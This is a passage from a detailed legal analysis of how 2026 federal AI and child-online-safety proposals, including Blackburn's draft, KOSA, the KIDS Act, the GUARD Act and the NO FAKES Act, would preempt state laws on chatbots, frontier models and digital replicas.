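If so, her four areas may have rested on modest federal rules. The March draft would require large employers and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department every quarter on layoffs and hiring caused by AI. It would direct the Energy Department to seek agreements with data-center owners to protect electricity customers, and would deny federal incentives to owners who refused. It would also require outside audits of AI systems for discrimination based on political affiliation. Those titles did not appear to contain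 preemption language in March, so Blackburn would have had to add it, whether preemption covered only those requirements or each whole area.

The draft also partly settles whether state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, which her speech left open. Title I would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and let attorneys general sue for damages in state or federal court. They could not bring a separate case against a company while the FTC was suing it for the same violation. Title I contains no preemption clause.

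### Catastrophic risk and digital replicas: what changed after December

Some descriptions of Blackburn's bill rely on an older version with broader preemption. She previewed the plan in December without legislative text, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). Her office's December summary had two preemption provisions that are not in the March summary.

The first concerned catastrophic risk. Section 4 of the December version would have required large frontier developers to write plans for managing such risks, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. In return, it would have preempted state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A January 23 analysis in the National Law Review correctly described the bill as overriding those state laws.

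That description no longer fits the March draft. Blackburn removed the transparency duties and the preemption of state law that came with them. She kept the December version's program for the Energy Department to test the most advanced systems. The March draft applies it to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers could not release such a system without taking part, and a violation would cost them at least $1 million a day.

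A developer could take part in federal testing and still publish a safety plan that a state required, so the two obligations would not normally conflict. The developer's best argument would be that some of the federal testing would be classified, and a state law that forced it to disclose the findings could interfere with that testing. This argument might defeat one disclosure requirement, but not a whole state safety law. Preemption could return later, because the draft gives the energy secretary 360 days to recommend a plan for federal oversight of advanced AI.

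The March text therefore supports what all three accounts of the talks suggest, that the June deal would not override state catastrophic-risk laws. The December version makes this less certain, because Blackburn had been willing to override those laws in exchange for federal transparency rules and might have agreed to do so again.

The second provision concerned digital replicas. The December summary said that the bill would "largely preempt state laws addressing digital replicas to create a workable national standard." The March summary omits this sentence, but the policy probably did not change, because Title XII of the March draft is the NO FAKES Act, which has its own preemption clause. "Largely" suggests that some state replica laws would survive, though the clause would determine which ones.

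The carve-out for general laws also became shorter. In December it expressly included "a body of common law or a scheme of sectoral governance." Common law is the law that judges develop through cases, including much of the law on injuries, and sectoral governance would include a state's insurance rules. The March summary mentions only "generally applicable law." Blackburn's office may have just condensed the sentence, but if the bill itself had omitted those words, companies could have argued more easily that it displaced injury suits.

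On April 22, Blackburn presented the March draft as a way to carry out the White House's framework. Her release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), said the draft addressed the framework's "six key objectives." The law firm Alston & Bird counted seven recommendations in the framework. The six Blackburn named match the first six, and the seventh is preemption. She did call for "one rulebook," but her draft still let states write stricter rules on children's safety.

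Alston & Bird found that the draft generally reflected the White House's priorities but differed notably on copyright, developers' liability and the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields websites from lawsuits over what users post. The liability dispute was directly relevant to preemption because the White House wanted to stop states from punishing developers for other people's misuse of their models, while Blackburn wanted to give attorneys general and private parties new grounds to sue developers. The June negotiators had to settle that difference or leave liability out of the package.

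### The House draft: a three-year bar on regulating AI development

Section 121 of Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* puts the White House's demand about AI development into statutory language. It would prevent states and localities from enacting or enforcing "any law or regulation specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The ban would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

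*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) quotes a definition of "development" as what a developer does to a model before deployment. Development includes setting the goals of training, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. A company that fine-tunes another company's model also counts as a developer.

The draft exempts generally applicable laws and common-law remedies. It also exempts laws on what happens after a model is deployed, including how companies offer and use products built on it. A final exception protects the powers the act gives states, such as suing developers that violate the federal audit rules.

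In the invented state, the ID check and the overnight switch would probably survive because they govern a product already in use. The weapons tests are harder to classify. Annual tests of a chatbot already on the market seem to regulate it after deployment, but a test that a model had to pass before release would regulate its development.

The bar on state laws is much wider than the federal rules that would replace them. It covers "any" AI model, however small. The federal duties apply to frontier developers, which must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earned more than $50 million in the previous year. The heaviest duties, including independent audits, apply only to those that earned more than $500 million. A state law on how a small company trains a medical model could therefore be overridden with no federal rule replacing it. The audit requirement would also expire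 after three years, just as states regained their powers.

Even by the sponsors' account, the bar would override more than the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and later laws like them, though some commentators think it would reach only those. Trahan's office said that the draft would preempt a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

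Bullock, who co-wrote the analysis of Blackburn's 2025 compromise with Cruz, expects courts to go further. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so courts have no direct precedent. But courts applying similar clauses have often asked what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on slaughterhouses selling meat from animals that could not walk. Federal law prevented California from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, and the Court ruled that the sales ban effectively did that.

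By the same reasoning, the House draft would override a state law regulating the release of a model if companies could comply only by training the model differently. Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly override parts of Texas's AI law and Colorado's replacement for its discrimination statute. It might also override chatbot laws that protect children, such as Idaho's.

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the draft, said it would preserve "the ability of states and parents to protect children." She has a good argument, because the exception for deployment expressly includes laws on the "offering, or use" of AI products. States would be in a strong position if a company could comply by adding a filter or an age check, but a weaker one if it had to retrain the model. Bullock thinks preempting popular child-safety laws in a bill with no child-safety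 rules makes no political sense, and favors narrower, issue-by-issue preemption.

The House draft is weak evidence of what Blackburn and the White House were negotiating. It has different sponsors and a different subject, and Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of imposing strict requirements on companies. The draft is mainly useful as a model for the clause that the administration might have tried to add. If the White House had revived its demand for a bar on regulating AI development, it could have copied the wording of Section 121.

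The two proposals would have nearly opposite effects. The House draft would suspend state frontier-safety laws for three years but probably leave most child-safety laws in force. The deal Blackburn described would end states' power over children's online safety but still let them regulate frontier models.

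## State laws on children's online safety and chatbots

State laws protecting children online were the most exposed to the deal, because under every account of the June talks it would affect at least some of them. Of the two federal bills at the center of the package, KOSA, as Blackburn introduced it, would let states give minors more protection than it does, while the App Store Accountability Act would override any state law "related to" its provisions, even a stricter one. The negotiators had to choose between these approaches and decide whether to include any federal rule on chatbots.

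### What KOSA and the app-store bill require

The U.S. Senate's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2025) covers social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that people under 17 are likely to use. It requires companies to use reasonable care in designing features that keep minors online, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications, to prevent or reduce listed harms, including eating disorders, suicidal behavior, compulsive use, sexual exploitation and drug sales. This duty of care applies only where a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm and would agree that the feature contributes to it.

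The duty of care does not require companies to stop minors from searching for content on their own. A platform doesn't have to hide results from a 14-year-old who searches for extreme diets, but it may breach the duty if autoplay then shows her similar videos until two in the morning.

KOSA also requires platforms to restrict addictive features by default, let minors limit who can contact them, and give parents control over purchases and time online. These rules apply when a company knows that a user is a minor or when the circumstances fairly imply it. But KOSA does not require companies to verify anyone's age, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026).

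The U.S. Senate's *App Store Accountability Act* (2025), sponsored by Mike Lee of Utah, would supply much of that missing information. App stores with more than five million American users would have to verify each customer's age category when the customer opens an account. They would also have to link a minor's account to a parent's and get the parent's consent before the minor downloads an app or buys anything in it. The store would then send the user's age category to the app's developer. Receiving it would count as actual knowledge of that category, so a social media company could no longer claim not to know that a user was 13.

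The app-store bill puts 16- and 17-year-olds in one age category, while KOSA protects only people under 17. A platform would not be able to determine from the age signal alone whether KOSA applied to a user in that category.

### The two preemption clauses

Section 301 of KOSA preempts a state law "only to the extent that" it "conflicts with a provision of this Act," and allows states to enact laws with "greater protection to minors." It therefore sets a minimum standard, an approach Blackburn also used in her March draft.

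Section 9 of the app-store bill bars states from keeping or enforcing any law "related to the provisions of this Act." The only exceptions are contract law and tort law, which covers injuries.

Blackburn said in her June 17 speech that the package would include the text of KOSA and that states could no longer pass stricter laws. These statements conflict if she meant all of KOSA, because Section 301 would have let states continue to pass such laws. She may have planned to delete Section 301 or override it with a clause covering the whole package. Either would fit her office's description of subject-matter preemption. If the negotiators had kept both Section 301 and a broader clause without saying which controlled, a court would have had to decide.

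Section 9 could also reach well beyond app stores. If a state required social-media companies to get a parent's consent before a minor opens an account, a company would argue that the law relates to age verification and parental consent, the main subjects of the federal bill. The state could reasonably reply that the bill's text assumes other laws with age rules will exist, because it lets developers request age data "to comply with an applicable law or regulation." The company could answer that federal law already has such rules, including the children's privacy rule.

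The airline cases favor the company, at least where a state requires its own age check. Section 9 is a weaker basis for overriding a state law that regulates design and applies only to users the company already knows are minors.

### The KIDS Act

On June 29, 2026, the House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act by 267 votes to 117, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). The act sets a federal floor, which means states can adopt stricter rules. It combines more than a dozen proposals, including a version of KOSA without the duty of care.

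The House bill would instead require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, sales of drugs and similar products, and financial deception. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate duty also covers eating disorders, suicidal behavior, depression, anxiety and compulsive use. The House bill does require platforms to offer safeguards that limit compulsive design features. But a company could probably meet its general obligation by enforcing a sound written policy, while the Senate version would let a regulator challenge the platform's design.

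Section 704, as printed in the Congressional Record (2026), preempts state laws only where they conflict with the act. It leaves in force state contract, tort and product-liability law, and any state law that gives minors greater protection. It would also replace the current preemption clause in the existing federal law on children's online privacy with the same language.

The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) gives two examples. The federal act would probably preempt a state law that barred gaming platforms from limiting any user's spending, because the act requires such limits for minors. A state law that gave parents more controls than the act requires could remain in force.

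Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called the act "a floor, not a ceiling" during the House debate. He said the clause was meant to let states pass stronger laws, including ones with a duty of care, and let existing lawsuits against social-media and chatbot companies continue. Courts don't always give weight to what a legislator says in debate, but the text supports his reading.

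By contrast, the committee's March version would have stopped states from enacting or enforcing their own children's online safety laws, and Democrats objected, according to The Washington Times (2026). The two parties agreed on the federal floor in June, while Blackburn was describing a deal that would have barred states from legislating on the subject.

The House bill therefore imposed weaker federal duties than Blackburn's deal but left states free to add to them. By Blackburn's description, her deal ended states' power to go further. Her version would probably have helped children more in states with no such law, but the House bill might have protected them better in states that already imposed a duty of care and let families sue.

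Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, KOSA's lead Democratic sponsor, rejected the House bill the day it passed. Their joint statement, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026), called it "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability." The statement criticized the bill for lacking a duty of care and did not mention preemption.

Forty state attorneys general had also supported the Senate's KOSA and opposed its House counterpart in a February letter to congressional leaders, according to Kelley Drye's *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill*. The letter is weak evidence of whether they would have accepted the June deal, since the KOSA they endorsed had a clause letting states pass stricter laws.

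### Four state laws under the three accounts

No one had published the deal's text, so the results below are inferences from descriptions of it. "Broad White House proposal" means the wider of the two options that advocates said officials raised on June 8. The last column applies KOSA's preemption clause. The narrower option, which covered only conflicting laws, would have had much the same effect as that clause.

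| State law | Blackburn's office (three bills) | Broad White House proposal | Blackburn's speech (four areas) | KOSA's own clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee: age checks and parental consent for social media | Probably falls | Falls | Probably falls | Stands |
| Vermont: age-appropriate design code | Probably falls | Probably falls for social media | Falls | Stands |
| Utah: age checks and parental consent in app stores | Falls | Probably falls | Probably falls | Stands |
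| California: companion chatbots (SB 243) | Probably stands | Probably falls | May fall, at least for minors | Stands |

Tennessee's Protecting Children from Social Media Act (2024) requires social-media companies to verify the ages of people who open accounts and get a parent's consent for minors. Parents can set daily time limits. The law took effect in January 2025, and the state attorney general enforces it. In June 2025, a federal judge declined to block it while a lawsuit went ahead.

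The broad White House proposal, as Mitchell described it, covered this law more clearly than the other three, and Blackburn's office had also listed age verification. Blackburn was therefore negotiating a deal that would probably have overridden one of her own state's child-safety laws. Tennessee could have kept the law if the package had used KOSA's clause for everything.

Vermont's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act (2025) regulates how companies build products that children use, rather than who may open an account. Under its minimum duty of care, companies may not use minors' data or design products in ways that foreseeably cause emotional distress or compulsive use. They must also give minors the most private default settings. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the state attorney general enforces it.

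Vermont's law and KOSA both impose a duty of care over design, so they cover the same subject even if "subject" is defined narrowly. Vermont could try to save part of its law by arguing that it is a privacy statute, since KOSA is mainly about safety. That argument would be stronger for the default privacy settings than for the duty of care.

**Utah.** Utah's App Store Accountability Act (2025) requires much the same age checks and parental consent as Lee's federal bill. As first enacted, it also let parents sue for violations. Under the federal bill, the FTC and state attorneys general would bring the cases. Section 9 exempts tort law from preemption, but the exemption probably would not cover a right to sue created only by Utah's statute.

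Utah's legislature has since passed the *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026), which add requirements for apps pre-installed on a device and change the enforcement rules. Lee's bill, as introduced, regulates downloads and purchases but has no rule on pre-installed apps. The words "related to" could therefore override Utah's new requirements without replacing them.

California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. The operator must also take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000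 per violation, whichever is greater.

The main reason to think California's SB 243 would have survived the version from Blackburn's office is that her office named no chatbot bill. The broad White House proposal covered "state GUARD Acts." Read narrowly, that might mean only laws that keep minors off AI companions altogether, as the federal GUARD Act would. This reading would exclude SB 243, which lets minors use companions with safeguards. But the officials were reportedly discussing children's safety laws in general, so the White House proposal probably put SB 243 at risk too.

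If the deal had covered only children's safety, SB 243 might have survived in part. Its suicide procedure protects users of any age, so California could have argued that the procedure is not a children's safety measure. The three-hour reminders apply only to minors and would have been harder to save, so the law might have lost its protections specific to children.

### Why chatbot laws depended on the GUARD Act

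Other states had gone further than California or were about to. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported that in June New York's legislature passed S 9051, which would ban companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18. The state attorney general could seek up to $25,000 per violation. Washington State's law, which is less strict than New York's bill, requires companies to tell minors that the chatbot is not human and to take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit content and prolonged emotional relationships, according to K-12 Dive. It exempts tools used specifically for education. Oregon passed a similar law.

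KOSA would not have replaced most of these rules. As introduced, it defines an "online platform" as a service that "predominantly provides a community forum for user-generated content." A chatbot that talks to one person at a time is not a community forum. A site where users publish their own chatbot characters might be one, and a regulator could argue that a companion app is a "messaging application." But the bill doesn't mention chatbots, and companies would have contested both readings.

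The GUARD Act, sponsored by Josh Hawley of Missouri, was the federal bill written to address the problem. It would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not licensed professionals, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30 in front of parents whose children had died or harmed themselves after using chatbots. By mid-May it was on the Senate calendar, ready for a floor vote.

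The GUARD Act was not in the package in early June, and the effect of adding it depended on how the negotiators wrote the preemption clause:

| Scope of preemption | GUARD Act in the package | GUARD Act left out |
|---|---|---|
| Only the subjects of the included bills | Federal rules replace state chatbot laws, unless the GUARD Act keeps its own clause sparing them | State chatbot laws mostly stand |
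| All children's online safety laws | Federal rules replace state chatbot laws, unless the GUARD Act keeps its own clause sparing them | State chatbot laws fall with almost no federal replacement |

The first row shows a risk for the advocates who wanted the GUARD Act included. If the deal barred states only from regulating subjects that the federal bills cover, adding a chatbot bill would bar them from regulating chatbots too. California could then lose a chatbot law that it would have kept if Congress had done nothing about chatbots.

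The GUARD Act's provisions on state law could prevent that. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says it would "allow states to enact their own protections," and Blackburn's March draft included a version that left equally protective state laws in force. The advocates therefore needed the negotiators to include the GUARD Act and exempt it from any broader preemption clause.

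The case at the bottom right of the table worried them most. If the deal overrode Washington's law and no federal chatbot rule passed, a company could stop telling a 15-year-old that her AI boyfriend was a machine. The FTC might still protect her through its general power over unfair practices, and her family might be able to sue for an injury if the deal preserved such suits. Both remedies usually apply after something has gone wrong, while Washington's law requires safeguards from the start.

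Companies could keep the safeguards voluntarily. Social-media companies already offer some of what KOSA would require, such as Instagram's private-by-default accounts for teenagers. But the Congressional Research Service notes that no federal law stops platforms from withdrawing these protections, and it cites a study finding that some safety features did not work as described.

The chatbot part of the KIDS Act was another possible federal rule, and it would let minors keep using AI companions. It would require a disclosure to minors at the start of the first conversation and whenever they ask whether they are talking to an AI. Chatbots would have to offer crisis resources when a minor brings up suicide and suggest a break after three hours of continuous use. They could not falsely claim to be licensed professionals.

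Senator Cruz's CHATBOT Act would instead put parents in charge. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, the bill would require a parent's consent before a teenager could open an account, as well as family accounts through which parents could supervise their children. If a child on a family account became suicidal, the company would have to notify the parent. The committee approved the bill on August 5, together with KOSA and a bill that would ban advertising to minors on chatbots. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, reported that Cruz and Cantwell disagreed even over how long a chatbot should remember a child's conversations. Cruz wanted to let parents choose a longer period, partly because memory helps with tasks such as learning a language.

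A federal chatbot rule could have meant a ban, a parental-consent system or a few disclosures. New York would have lost little if the GUARD Act had replaced its ban, but Congress would have defeated the ban's main purpose if it had substituted the House's disclosures and barred states from doing more.

### Pornography sites and the SCREEN Act

Advocates also wanted the SCREEN Act added to the package. The House version would apply to sites where more than one-third of the material is sexual content harmful to minors. Those sites would have to use technology to determine whether a visitor is more likely than not a minor, and could not rely on the visitor's word alone.

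Child-safety groups thought the House version was too weak and preferred a Senate bill by Jim Banks of Indiana. Mitchell reported in mid-June that they disliked the House version's preemption language and its threshold, which she gave as 30%. The KIDS Act's floor addressed the preemption complaint by letting states keep stricter rules, such as one covering sites with a smaller share of pornography. If the Blackburn package had adopted the House threshold and barred states from regulating the subject, some sites that a state now regulates might have escaped age checks.

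Even so, one of Mitchell's sources thought adding the bill would make the package easier to pass in the House. A poll for the American Principles Project found that 81% of Americans supported age checks for pornography. On August 5, the Senate Commerce Committee voted 15 to 13 along party lines for the Senate version, but the committee said it needed a second vote to satisfy the rule on in-person attendance.

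### Should preemption go only as far as protection?

Cochrane, of the Institute for Family Studies, objected to broad preemption, telling Mitchell it would "preempt far more than what you protect." He wanted preemption limited to the protections the federal legislation provided. Thayer likewise said that "broader preemption demands broader federal protections."

By that test, the broad White House proposal fails on chatbots, while the subject-matter preemption that Blackburn's office described comes much closer.

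A federal rule can cover the same subject as a state law and still be weaker. The KIDS Act's chatbot rules and New York's ban both deal with minors using AI companions, but if Congress had enacted the KIDS Act's rules and overridden New York's ban, minors in New York would have had less protection. Advocates who wanted strong protections needed either a strong federal rule or a federal floor, which would let states set stricter rules.

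Some advocates were suspicious because Meta had reportedly dropped its opposition to the package. Its reported reasons were preemption and the app-store bill, which could shift some liability to Apple and Google. One advocate who had worked on KOSA told Mitchell that if Meta no longer opposed the bill, "it's a KOSA that I wouldn't want." Meta's change of position is a reason to read the text closely, though a company can accept a demanding federal law because it prefers one set of rules to many.

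The case for a national rule rests on that preference. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns that a patchwork would complicate compliance and still fail to protect children. Thayer counts hundreds of online child-safety bills in 27 states in the first half of 2026, and says many lawmakers fear that differing state AI laws will slow American companies competing with China.

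Both figures count bills, and most bills never become law, but the laws and bills described above already differ considerably. A company offering an AI companion nationwide might have to exclude a 16-year-old in New York, send her reminders in California and guard against emotional dependence in Washington, so it would need to know her age and state. If it applied the strictest rule everywhere instead, New York's legislature would in effect decide what teenagers in Texas may use.

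The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *House Guts KOSA of Key Protections* replies that technology companies already manage different state rules on privacy, gambling and pornography, and can manage these too. This argument is persuasive for Apple, Google and Meta, but less so for a small developer, which would face the same range of rules with far fewer lawyers.

A convincing case for a uniform national rule does not settle what the rule should contain. Ambrose favors parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards, but opposes blanket bans and the age-verification requirements that states have borrowed from social-media laws. Many advocates wanted the GUARD Act because it contains a ban and an age check. Preemption would have made that disagreement matter more, because the side that lost in Congress could not have tried again in the states. It would also have affected both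 parties' state laws. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, found both Republican- and Democratic-led states restricting how chatbots deal with children.

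## State laws on digital replicas

Digital replicas were the only part of the deal with detailed bill text public during the June talks. Blackburn said the package would include the text of the NO FAKES Act, which she and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, had introduced in May. The act's preemption clause would spare Tennessee's ELVIS Act and other replica laws that existed on January 2, 2025, but override many newer ones. A broader clause covering the whole package could have overridden the older laws too.

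The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, the day after Blackburn's speech. Some senators thought it still needed refining to avoid chilling speech, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

### What the NO FAKES Act would create

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person's voice or appearance. It must present a performance the person never gave, or a real one whose fundamental character someone has materially altered. The definition would cover a song in a cloned voice but not one sung by a human impressionist, whose voice isn't computer-generated.

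Everyone, famous or not, would have a property right to authorize digital replicas of their voice or likeness. People could license the right during their lifetime but not sell it. A license could last up to ten years and would have to include a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A minor's license could last up to five years and would need court approval. Heirs would hold the right for ten years after a death and could renew it every five years if they kept the voice or likeness in public use, up to a maximum of 70 years.

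The act would let people sue anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorized replica of them available to the public. They could also sue the distributor of a product designed primarily to make unauthorized replicas of "specifically identified" people. The maker of a general-purpose image generator would usually not be liable for replicas its customers make. News reports, documentaries, criticism and parody would be largely exempt, unless the replica is sexually explicit.

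Websites that host users' uploads would have to follow a notice-and-takedown procedure. Suppose someone uploads a fake song in a Nashville singer's voice:

1. The singer or her record label sends a notice to the site's registered agent.
2. The site removes the song as soon as is technologically and practically feasible. It also removes later uploads that match the song's digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from the file.
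3. The uploader can respond with a notarized counter-notice. The site may then restore the song after at least 14 days, unless the singer sues.

A site that follows the procedure is not liable and has no general duty to monitor uploads. One that makes no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work. The uploader could owe $5,000 per work or the singer's losses plus the uploader's profits, whichever is more. The act counts as an intellectual property law, so websites could not use Section 230 as a defense.

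### The preemption clause

Subsection (g) overrides a state "cause of action" (a legal ground for a lawsuit) that protects a person's voice or visual likeness in connection with a digital replica "in an expressive work." Each of these terms limits the override. A state criminal penalty is not ordinarily called a cause of action, and a suit over the misuse of someone's name or of a genuine photograph does not involve a digital replica.

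The act does not define "expressive work." Courts often use the term for films, songs and books, as distinct from advertising. If they read it that way here, a state could still pass a new law letting an actor sue over a cloned voice in a car commercial. The advertiser would argue that a commercial can be expressive too. The law firm O'Melveny summarized an earlier version of the bill as preempting all state claims over replicas outside its exceptions, but that reading would give the words "in an expressive work" little effect.

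The act then lists claims that it does not preempt:

- claims regarding a digital replica, under state statutes or common law, that existed on January 2, 2025;
- claims under state statutes that specifically regulate sexually explicit or election-related replicas, whenever the state passed them;
- claims that existed on January 2, 2025, against distributors of products "capable of producing" replicas.

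The cut-off date probably reflects the states' legislative calendars, since replica laws in California, Illinois and New York took effect on January 1, 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office described the bill as "preempting future state laws regulating digital replicas" in its May announcement, *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), but the clause would also override laws that states had already passed since the cut-off.

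The exception for sexually explicit replicas uses a definition from federal criminal law that covers sexual acts and the "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals or pubic area. Some nude pictures do not meet that definition, so the exception might only partly protect a new state law against fake nude pictures. The act does not define "election-related," so courts would have to decide whether the election-related exception covers, for example, a fake video of a senator who is not running that year.

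### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's ELVIS Act would survive in whole under the NO FAKES Act's clause preserving earlier state laws. The ELVIS Act took effect on July 1, 2024, six months before the clause's cut-off, and extended the state's protection of names and likenesses to voices, including simulated ones. People can sue anyone who makes their voice or likeness available to the public knowing the use is unauthorized. They can also sue anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission.

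The federal act does not override either kind of claim. Violating the ELVIS Act is also a misdemeanor, and the preemption clause probably does not cover prosecutions because they are not causes of action. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) concluded more cautiously that at least two state laws, including Tennessee's, "might avoid preemption."

A website could also argue that promptly removing a replica defeats a suit under Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Under the federal takedown rules, a site that does so "shall not be liable," and those words are not expressly limited to federal claims, while the neighboring protection for toolmakers covers only liability "under this section." The site could argue that Congress intended this difference. Tennessee would have the better argument, because the list of exceptions applies to everything in the section, including the takedown rules.

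Keeping the ELVIS Act would matter to Tennesseans because it goes further than the federal act in some respects. For example, an app that clones any voice from a short clip is not designed to copy "specifically identified" people, so its distributor would probably not be liable under the federal act unless it marketed the app for that purpose. Under the ELVIS Act, a Tennessee singer could still argue that the app's primary purpose is unauthorized copying.

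Tennessee's protection can also continue indefinitely after death while heirs keep using the name or likeness commercially, whereas the federal right would end 70 years after death. For Elvis Presley, who died in 1977, that would be 2047. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), which Coons and Blackburn proposed, would require his estate to register first, as it would for anyone who died at least ten years before enactment.

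Tennessee would have less power to update its law. If it created a new kind of claim over AI-generated songs in 2027, the federal act would override it because the claim would not have existed on the cut-off date. Other states could no longer copy the ELVIS Act's rules for songs and films. The Nashville Songwriters Association saw this as less of a loss, saying the federal bill "emulates" the ELVIS Act and makes its tools available nationwide.

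### California and New York

California's Assembly Bill 1836 would also survive in whole, but only because it took effect on January 1, 2025, one day before the cut-off. It lets the heirs of a deceased personality sue for at least $10,000 over an unauthorized digital replica in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording, a kind of claim the federal clause would otherwise override.

Section 50-f of New York's Civil Rights Law would survive in part. Since 2021, it has let the heirs of deceased performers sue over certain replicas in scripted films and live musical performances. Heirs originally had to show that the public was likely to think they had authorized the use, and a conspicuous disclaimer could defeat the claim. New York amended the law in December 2025 to strengthen the requirement to get heirs' consent.

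The federal act would preserve claims that heirs could already bring under the original version of New York's section 50-f. It would probably override claims that exist only because of the amendments, at least where the replica appears in a film or song. New York could argue that section 50-f itself was "in existence" on the cut-off date, so the exception also covers later amendments. The exception's wording allows that reading, but this would let a state avoid preemption by adding new claims to an old statute.

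Heirs might lose little either way. A disclaimer is no defense under the NO FAKES Act, so an heir who could not use the New York amendments could sue under that act instead, as long as the federal right had not expired.

Another New York law, in effect since June 2026, requires advertisers to disclose their use of "synthetic performers." The federal clause would not affect it, because the term refers to invented people who do not resemble any identifiable performer.

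### A broader clause for the whole package

These results assume that the June package kept the NO FAKES Act's preemption clause and added nothing broader. Blackburn's description fits that clause better than it fits KOSA's. She said states "will not be able to legislate," which could mean that they can't pass new replica laws but can keep existing ones. Her office described subject-matter preemption, which could cover both new and existing laws.

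| State law | NO FAKES Act's own clause | Package-wide bar on replica laws, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee: ELVIS Act | Survives in whole | Falls as applied to replicas |
| California: Assembly Bill 1836 | Survives in whole | Falls |
| New York: section 50-f | Survives in part; claims added in 2025 probably fall | Falls as applied to replicas |
| A new state law on replicas in songs and films | Falls | Falls |
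| A new state law on sexually explicit replicas | Mostly survives | Falls unless the package keeps the exception |

Under the U.S. Senate's May version of the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), nothing "in this Act" could preempt the protected state claims. The committee's version replaced "this Act" with "this section." The change makes no difference while the bill stands alone, because that section contains all its substantive rules. If the bill became part of a larger package, however, the committee's wording would protect the ELVIS Act only from the NO FAKES section, not from a preemption clause elsewhere in the package.

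The change was probably technical, and a court would try to reconcile the two clauses, perhaps by letting the more specific one control. But keeping the ELVIS Act would have required the exceptions to apply to the whole package. Blackburn is unlikely to have knowingly agreed to override the law she had defended in 2025.

### The March draft

Blackburn's March draft would have produced nearly the same results. Its Title XII copied the 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act almost word for word, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026). That version had the same January 2, 2025, cut-off and the same exceptions for sexually explicit and election-related replicas, according to Baker Botts' *Federal Lawmakers Reintroduce NO FAKES Act to Combat Unauthorized Digital Replica*. If the bill already contained the same clause in December, that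 month's summary was misleading in promising to "largely preempt" state replica laws, because the clause would have left most existing laws in force.

The March draft had a different general carve-out. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) quotes the draft as expressly protecting "a body of common law" along with other general laws. The March summary omits those words.

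The March draft's general carve-out could matter to someone suing under the common-law right of publicity, which judges developed to stop people from exploiting others' identities. If a state's judges first recognized a claim over AI voice clones in 2027, the NO FAKES Act on its own would override that claim for songs and films. Under the March draft, a singer could argue that the general carve-out saved her claim. The company she sued would answer that Title XII's more specific clause controlled.

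### Creators' intellectual property and training data

The NO FAKES Act would not affect state laws on AI training data, but the wider bar on creators' intellectual property that MLex reported from Blackburn's speech might affect them.

Trahan's office said the House draft would preempt California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether the data contain copyrighted works. A songwriter can use a summary to judge whether a company might have trained on her songs.

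Title XIII of the March draft took a different approach, letting a copyright owner use a subpoena to find out whether a developer had used her work if she first swore to a good-faith belief that it had. A company could comply with both Title XIII and California's training-data transparency law, so a clause that preempted only conflicting state laws would leave California's in force. If Congress barred states from regulating training-data transparency, songwriters would lose the public summaries that might justify a subpoena.

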